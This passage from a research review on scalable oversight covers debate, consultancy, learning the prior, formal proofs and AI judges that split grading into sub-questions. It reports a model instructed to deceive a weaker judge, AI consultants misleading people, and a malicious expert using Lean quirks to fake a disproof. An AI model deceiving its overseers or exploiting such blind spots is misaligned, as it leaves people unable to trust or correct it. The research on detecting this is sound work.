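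Haiku thus accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's deliberate falsehoods than of its honest mistakes, but this doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and probably harder still for Haiku, whereas the deliberate falsehoods covered all 198 questions, including ones Haiku could answer by itself. Sonnet was also only following an instruction to deceive, and had not been trained to find out what Haiku would believe.

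### People who already have an opinion

Human judges often know a little about a subject and have a firm opinion on it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied such judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each person judged a claim before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and could ask questions in every round.

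| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy overall, though for sceptical judges the difference could be due to chance. A single consultant did harm mostly by leading judges to give up correct beliefs. Judges who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Being able to question the consultant did little to protect them.

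Still, 70.1% is a modest result, well below what people achieved with hidden stories. Judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Even the debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%. Part of the gap between the judges and the AI models was missing information, because the models had reference sources and the judges started without them.

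In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used subjects that laypeople more clearly lack the knowledge to follow. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an early OpenAI chat model for as long as they liked, and knew that it was right most of the time. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

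The instructions recommended that participants ask for specific facts before asking for the answer, and test each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself, which is close to asking sub-questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time.

Questioning the model led to fewer right answers overall than trusting it, but it did help participants catch some of the model's mistakes. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those, they had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In 20 others, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

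Half the participants first read an argument the model had written for each answer. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a further study, participants could check a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Research guidance from the model didn't help overall.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data behind *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may therefore have come from participants using their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy will stop working once people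 know nothing that the model doesn't.

### Knowledge that nobody can write out

All these experiments used arguments that an expert could put into words, but some expert knowledge may not take that form. Christiano (2020), in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, imagines a model that has read huge amounts of English and of Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, and becomes fluent in both without ever seeing a translation. A judge who knows no Klingon must then choose between one expert who claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and another who claims that it means "minor success".

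The judge could ask for phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is only weak evidence, so the judge would need many of them. To interpret any one phrase, the experts would first have to agree on what its other words mean, and those may be just as disputed. The model may also be unable to produce the phrases, just as people who speak Spanish and English can translate a word without remembering the sentences that taught them its meaning.

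A judge could handle a large number of phrases by checking a sample of them, as in the method of Li and colleagues. But sampling requires a list of the evidence and a judge who can assess each item, and the Klingon case has neither. In terms of the argument by induction, splitting the question never produces sub-questions that this judge can answer without help.

Christiano expects the problem to spread as models use data to learn things no person has ever known. A model might report an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. The model's owner would have to trust that intuition or risk losing out to competitors who trust theirs.

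Christiano proposed giving the judge the missing background in a form that can be tested against data, a method called learning the prior. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it with photos of dogs. Suppose people have to label dog breeds they don't know. They have one set of photos with correct labels, in which every husky stands on snow, and another set without labels, in which some huskies stand on grass. A model trained on the labelled photos might learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", and fail to recognise huskies on grass.

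Instead of training a model to label photos directly, Barnes suggests searching for a set of written instructions *z*, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." The best instructions maximise

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions. For each labelled photo *x*, the sum adds a measure of how probable the correct label *y* seems to a person following the instructions. Models trained to imitate people's judgments would supply most of these numbers, because the search needs far more of them than people could give. People then use the best-scoring instructions to label the new photos.

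The sensible rule and the white-pixel rule fit the snowy photos equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. If people find the sensible rule 1,000 times as plausible, it is easily the better choice. But if the white-pixel rule made the correct label 10% more likely on each of 100 photos, it would fit better by a factor of about 14,000, which would outweigh the 1,000-fold difference in plausibility.

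For Klingon, a helper model would explain phrases to a human judge, who would use the explanations to predict the next word of real Klingon texts. Training would reward explanations that lead to good predictions. The judge would then use the same helper to choose between two translations. The judge would no longer have to trace the experts' evidence, because the helper's explanations would already have proved useful for predicting real text.

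A commenter on Christiano's essay asked what would stop the helper from giving a false explanation that happens to reveal the next word. The helper could describe a spiky fruit that goes on pizza whenever the next word is "pineapple", whatever the text is about. The plausibility term is supposed to penalise such explanations, but Christiano admitted that nobody had a credible way to apply it to very complex ones. He called the scheme a "vague hope".

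Barnes considers the remedy more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The biggest doubt is whether words can convey some kinds of knowledge at a reasonable length. Written instructions that let a blind person recognise dogs from pixel values would be enormously long. An alternative is to give the person a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but then somebody has to check that the notes are true. A note calling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the labelled photos just as well as the correct note. Barnes also suggests using debate or iterated amplification to help people use instructions that are too long to read, but the remedy would then depend on the same kind of splitting that it was meant to support.

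### Questions on which experts disagree

More background knowledge wouldn't always help, because experts can't agree on the answers to some sub-questions. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety. A judge wants to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the evidence includes an experiment on a different model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw. One sub-question is how relevant this experiment is to the new system. Specialists who have read every detail can still disagree, and a serious misjudgment could invalidate any conclusion that relies on their answer.

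According to Bowkis and colleagues, methods such as debate and iterated amplification assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every sub-question. For the caffeine studies, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested asking many people and recording how they split. This deals with disagreement but not with an error that most experts share. For example, a panel of nineteenth-century physicists would have confirmed by a large majority that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

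Bowkis and colleagues allow that splitting still helps if people can judge each sub-question more accurately than the root question, even when the sub-questions remain hard. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. It seems quite plausible for a question like whether one experiment is relevant, which is at least narrower than whether a whole system is safe. But the judge then has to combine uncertain replies and work out how the uncertainties are linked.

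### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, the judge may need very little of the experts' knowledge. Mathematicians and AI developers now often write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. The judge in Irving and colleagues' example, who had to decide whether a lemma on page 1729 contained a mistake, could leave that dispute to the computer. An obfuscated argument fails too, because the checker rejects false steps.

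The judge must still decide whether the formal statement matches the question. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limits of their framework, since checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim. The mismatch can be small. In Lean, a widely used proof language, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean can therefore disprove the statement that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n*, even though it looks obviously true, because the left side equals 1 when *n* is 0. A malicious expert could use such a quirk to present a valid proof of something else as a disproof of a conjecture.

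Sub-questions suit this kind of dispute. The honest expert can point to the subtraction sign and ask what the formula gives when *n* is 0, and a judge who has never seen Lean can follow the calculation. For a definition of prime numbers, the judge can ask whether 9 satisfies it. The answers are short, and a computer can verify many of them.

Programming has a similar problem, with tests in place of formal statements. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the debates exposed places where the official tests didn't match the task description. Experts who argue about an answer can therefore also reveal that the automatic check measures the wrong thing.

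The judge still needs enough background to understand the question. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" takes a few minutes to explain, but a conjecture in modern algebraic geometry may rest on hundreds of definitions. A layperson can't tell whether the formal versions of those definitions match their intended meaning, even though the proof is beyond doubt. The judge has to understand only the first few lines of the proof instead of all of it, but learning to read those lines may still take years. Questions about eye surgery or the relevance of an experiment have no formal statement to start from.

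## Do AI judges choose better when the evaluation is split into sub-questions?

When ordinary software can't check an answer, developers often ask an AI model to grade it. AI judges have made large trees of sub-questions practical. Ought's film experiment needed 2,722 human judgments, while one method from 2026 makes more model calls than that to compare ten pairs of answers.

Usually, a person or, often, another AI model writes a list of criteria or sub-questions. The judge answers each one separately, and then a formula or a final judge combines the results. *CheckEval* (2024) uses yes-or-no questions, so "Is this a good summary?" might become "Does it name the main character?" and "Does it give the ending?" In *DecompEval* (2023), the model answers a question about each sentence of a text, then uses its answers as evidence when it rates the whole text. In factored evaluation, the judge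 receives answers to sub-questions in much the same way.

However, studies of this method usually leave out two central parts of factored evaluation. No opposing expert points out what the judge has overlooked, and without recursion the judge has to answer each sub-question directly, however hard it is. The judge can also normally read the whole answer, and often rates one answer instead of choosing between two. These studies mostly test whether splitting a judgment makes it more accurate. They provide much less evidence on whether sub-questions expose an expert who is trying to mislead.

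Early work with language models used sub-questions to make a model's written reasoning show how it had really reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023), a model answered each sub-question in a separate context, where it couldn't see its other work. This helped a lot with that aim, but kept only some of the accuracy that models gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Later researchers applied the same separation to grading, where accuracy is the main concern.

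### A hundred criteria at once

The largest gain comes from very long checklists. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, used attempts to repeat published research, which experts had graded against a hundred or more criteria each. An AI judge had to decide whether an attempt met each criterion. They compared three arrangements:

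- One call to the model gives all the verdicts.
- One call gives all the verdicts, but with as large a computing budget as all the split calls together.
- Several calls each give verdicts on a small group of criteria. Every call can still see the whole submission.

The second arrangement is the fair baseline, because it shows whether extra computing alone would produce the gain. Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *p* is the share of criteria on which judge and expert agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

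κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.60 means they agree on 80% of the criteria, and 0.79 means about 90%.

| Task | Judge | One call | One call, full budget | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated research, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

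On the research submission, the split judge scored between 0.73 and 0.79 however many criteria it covered, while both undivided judges stayed near 0.60. The gain on legal documents was much smaller, at 0.027 over a single call on the same budget (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.052). On the clinical trials, splitting helped only the weakest judge. Opus 4.8 scored 0.405 undivided and between 0.372 and 0.422 when split, depending on group size.

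Akinwande and colleagues explain this pattern by the judge's limited attention. Suppose one call must give *n* verdicts with a total budget of *b*. In their model, the chance that the judge catches an unmet criterion is

*r* × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*).

Here *r* is the chance that the material can reveal the failure, and *g* rises with the budget for each verdict. The third factor, *h*, stays near 1 until *n* exceeds the judge's capacity and then falls. A bigger budget raises only *g*, so it can't help a judge who has 116 things to keep track of. Splitting the evaluation can raise *h* by making *n* smaller. A stronger judge has a larger capacity, which would explain why 22 questions were too many for Haiku but not for Opus. In a test with artificial grading tasks, a formula of this kind accounted for 91% of the variation in agreement.

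The first factor matters most for factored evaluation. These judges always had the whole document, so splitting the list left *r* unchanged. Ought's film judges each saw only a few hundred characters, and splitting the argument into smaller steps could hide the context that would have revealed the flaw. The gain from dividing a long list among judges who could all read the whole document is therefore weak evidence that dividing up the reading would also help.

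Smaller groups weren't always better either. In one comparison on the research task, judges that handled 32 criteria per call reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for judges that handled one at a time and used about 23 times as much input. Haiku, however, did best on the clinical trials with one question per call.

A well-organised single call can sometimes match a split evaluation. Akinwande and colleagues asked a judge to assess all the criteria in one call by filling in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each. On legal tasks with a moderate number of criteria, this judge did about as well as the split one (0.614 and 0.611). On the research task, it trailed the split judge by 0.019 with 16 criteria and by 0.173 with 116.

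They also had the judge break a single criterion into smaller checks, which is closer to a second level of sub-questions. This made no difference or did harm in most combinations of task and judge. It clearly helped on one dataset, where the criteria divided naturally into things a judge could verify and a judge of middling strength gained 0.118. So the evidence for splitting mainly supports giving a judge fewer decisions at a time, and doesn't show that a judge can make a hard decision easier by breaking it up.

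### One comparison, many small questions

Choosing between two answers is a single decision, so there may be no overload for sub-questions to relieve. *SESSE* (2026) tests this case on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For each pair, the judge answers many small questions with "A", "B" or "not applicable", and the method counts the votes. The questions are based on mistakes the same judge had made on a separate set of pairs.

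Splitting the evaluation into sub-questions took about 282 model calls per pair of answers. For capable judges, the result didn't differ significantly from asking the judge to reason through the whole comparison. On reasoning and programming questions, judges did worse with the split evaluation. Small questions can't establish whether a program runs or a long derivation is valid, because both depend on all their parts working together. The votes on sub-questions helped people see why a judge had gone wrong and revealed some badly made test questions.

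When a judge does better with sub-questions, human ratings may account for some of the gain. A method that uses people's ratings to choose or weight its sub-questions gains information about what those people prefer. If the judge without sub-questions doesn't get the same information, comparing the two mixes the effect of splitting the evaluation with the effect of the ratings.

That concern doesn't apply to the results on long checklists, because the split and undivided judges there worked from the same criteria. A related concern arises when the criteria come from an answer already known to be good. In *Thomson* (2026), a company report on legal AI, an AI judge that gave each answer a single score had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings of four legal experts. A judge that used criteria taken from a model answer came much closer to the experts' ratings. It checked whether each point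 in the candidate's answer was accurate and relevant, and whether the candidate had covered what the model answer required. This is a good way to grade many answers to questions that an expert has already answered, but in factored evaluation nobody has a trusted answer to take the sub-questions from.

Rewording questions without using human labels as a guide may only make AI judges agree with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five AI judges on three sets of human-labelled texts. Another model clarified the grading instructions without seeing the human labels. The judges then agreed more often with one another, but no more often with the human labels.

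The same thing can happen with a checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), two models of very different strength, Haiku and Opus, graded reports with the same checklists as a third model, Sonnet. The models' answers agreed on at least 97% of 4,806 checks. But when repeated automatic revision spoiled a checklist, the results collapsed in the same way whichever model applied it. A panel of judges offers little protection against a bad question if all its members read the question the same way. Factored evaluation at least lets an opposing expert say that the judge is asking the wrong thing.

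### Which text should the judge take apart?

A judge who compares an answer with a trusted reference can split either the answer or the reference into parts, and the choice makes a large difference. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of deciding whether the reference fully supported an answer, partly supported it or did not support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Each method used a single model call, with similarly detailed instructions.

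The questions came from three existing tests. In TruthfulQA, the bad answers are common misconceptions. In the other two, ASQA and QAMPARI, the bad answers contain only half of what they should. These are GPT-4.1's accuracies on 400 answers from each:

| What the judge does | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer as a whole | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Splits the answer into claims | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
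| Splits the reference into claims | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Splits both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

On ASQA, splitting the reference made GPT-4.1 much more accurate than not splitting at all, and splitting the answer made it much less accurate. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other judges. An incomplete answer can contain only true claims, so a judge that checks those claims one by one finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it looked for each item of the reference in the answer. Splitting both was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone, and used more computing.

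Ought's film judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. They needed a question such as "What would the review say if this claim were true?", or an opponent who could point out what was missing. A sub-question about each existing claim would not have helped them much.

The size of the ASQA gain depends heavily on how Zhang built the test. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones were mechanically cut halves, so the labels measured almost the same thing as checking off every item in the reference. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a looser idea of completeness. On those, judges who split the answer did slightly better than judges who took it whole, which reverses the original order. A result of this kind can therefore change with the definition of a good answer, even if the judges and the texts stay the same.

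### Adding up the checks, or letting one of them veto

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives an example of what a single score can hide. Asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup, an AI model replies that Qatar hosted it, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The reasoning is clear and the conclusion follows from the earlier steps, but the second step is false.

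One study scored each step of an argument on seven criteria, including logic, factual support, confidence and padding, and took a weighted average. Factual support counted for 20%, so a step with no factual support but full marks on the other six criteria would still get a high score, 0.8 out of 1. To prevent this, the researchers set the score to the lower of logic and factual support whenever either fell below 0.5. They then used the scores as a reward for training a small model. The trained model was no more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, and removing any one of the seven criteria made no significant difference.

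A rule about when the judge could overrule a majority did help. Four trained models each answered a question, and the most common answer won by default. On questions about a set of documents, the judge's preferred answer could replace the majority's only if it appeared word for word in the retrieved text and the majority's did not. If neither appeared there, a repaired answer that did could win instead. For arithmetic, the system calculated the result separately, checked it for consistency, and used it in place of the majority's answer.

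| | Majority | Judge decides freely | Judge bound by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arithmetic problems | 279 right | 284 right | 291 right |
| 300 questions on documents | 46 right | 47 right | 52 right |

The gains over a free judge are small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.14 and *p* = 0.06), although the rule beat the majority on both sets. The judge was also a small model, with seven billion parameters. In a further test on 30 questions, the judge got three right when given full authority, while the majority got six.

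Averaging failed as a training reward, while ruling answers out worked for selecting finished answers and used a different, much simpler check, so the two methods can't be compared cleanly. Still, it makes sense that one reliable test should be able to block an answer whatever its other merits. For example, an answer that contradicts the documents should be rejected even if it is concise.

Ought's weakest-link rule worked on the same principle but rejected most true claims, probably largely because any one of many unreliable checks could reject a claim. The word-for-word test rarely approves something the documents never mention, but it does reject correct paraphrases.

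The final judgment can also be wrong even when the smaller judgments are right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies AI judges that are allowed to answer that the evidence conflicts but often pick a side anyway. In one version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim without giving a verdict. It then decided in a fresh context, where it was given its own list and the original evidence. Four judges corrected 42% to 55% of the cases in which they had previously picked a side without justification.

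Some of that improvement came from the judge answering "conflicting" more often overall. In one comparison, when the evidence was listed, the judge made 17 fewer unjustified choices of a side but reported 11 more unjustified conflicts. It had become more cautious without getting much better at telling whether the evidence conflicted. This may still be worthwhile in training, where false acceptance does more damage, but it is of little use when the judge has to pick one of two answers.

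### Judging research proposals

The studies above used fairly clear criteria. TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, is a much harder case because its labelers had trouble agreeing. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, who scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again.

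Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments made with strong confidence. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing each label with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the labeller's discussion. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

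The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60% could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing on 92 pairs would also be expected to score roughly 60%. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason is better evidence of some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

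Nobody seems to have tried sub-questions on TASTE. Baig and colleagues tested having models reason more, giving them the human researchers' scoring guide, and showing them examples of earlier preferences. Most models did better with the guide or the examples than when simply asked to choose, but combining the two didn't always beat the guide alone. With examples, models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

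They also tried the simplest split, showing the judge one proposal at a time and comparing the two scores. With the most reasoning, Fable 5 reached 58%, about the same as when it saw both proposals together. However, the judge still scored each proposal as a whole, without sub-questions.

Sub-questions might fix one of the models' mistakes. Each proposal responded to a question about a research problem. The scoring guide told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered that question, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same question. A judge who answered separate sub-questions about importance and feasibility might focus less on how well each proposal answered the original question, as long as none of the sub-questions drew attention back to it.

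The recorded discussions suggest how many disagreements sub-questions could resolve. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Sub-questions with quotations and references could resolve most of these. In another 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as whether a technique would work on other models. A judge can ask about these predictions, but no document settles them, and the experiments that would are often the ones under discussion.

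A further 21% arose because researchers valued importance, feasibility and novelty differently, or combined them differently into an overall preference. Splitting the evaluation into those three questions would show exactly where the researchers disagree. But the judge still would not know how much weight to give each reply, and an AI model could learn that only from the preferences of particular people.

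The researchers and Fable 5 may also have had too little time. In the online discussion of the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, one reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had used little computing and had no web search. With more time, the researchers might have settled some factual disagreements themselves, which would have made the labels more reliable for testing sub-questions.
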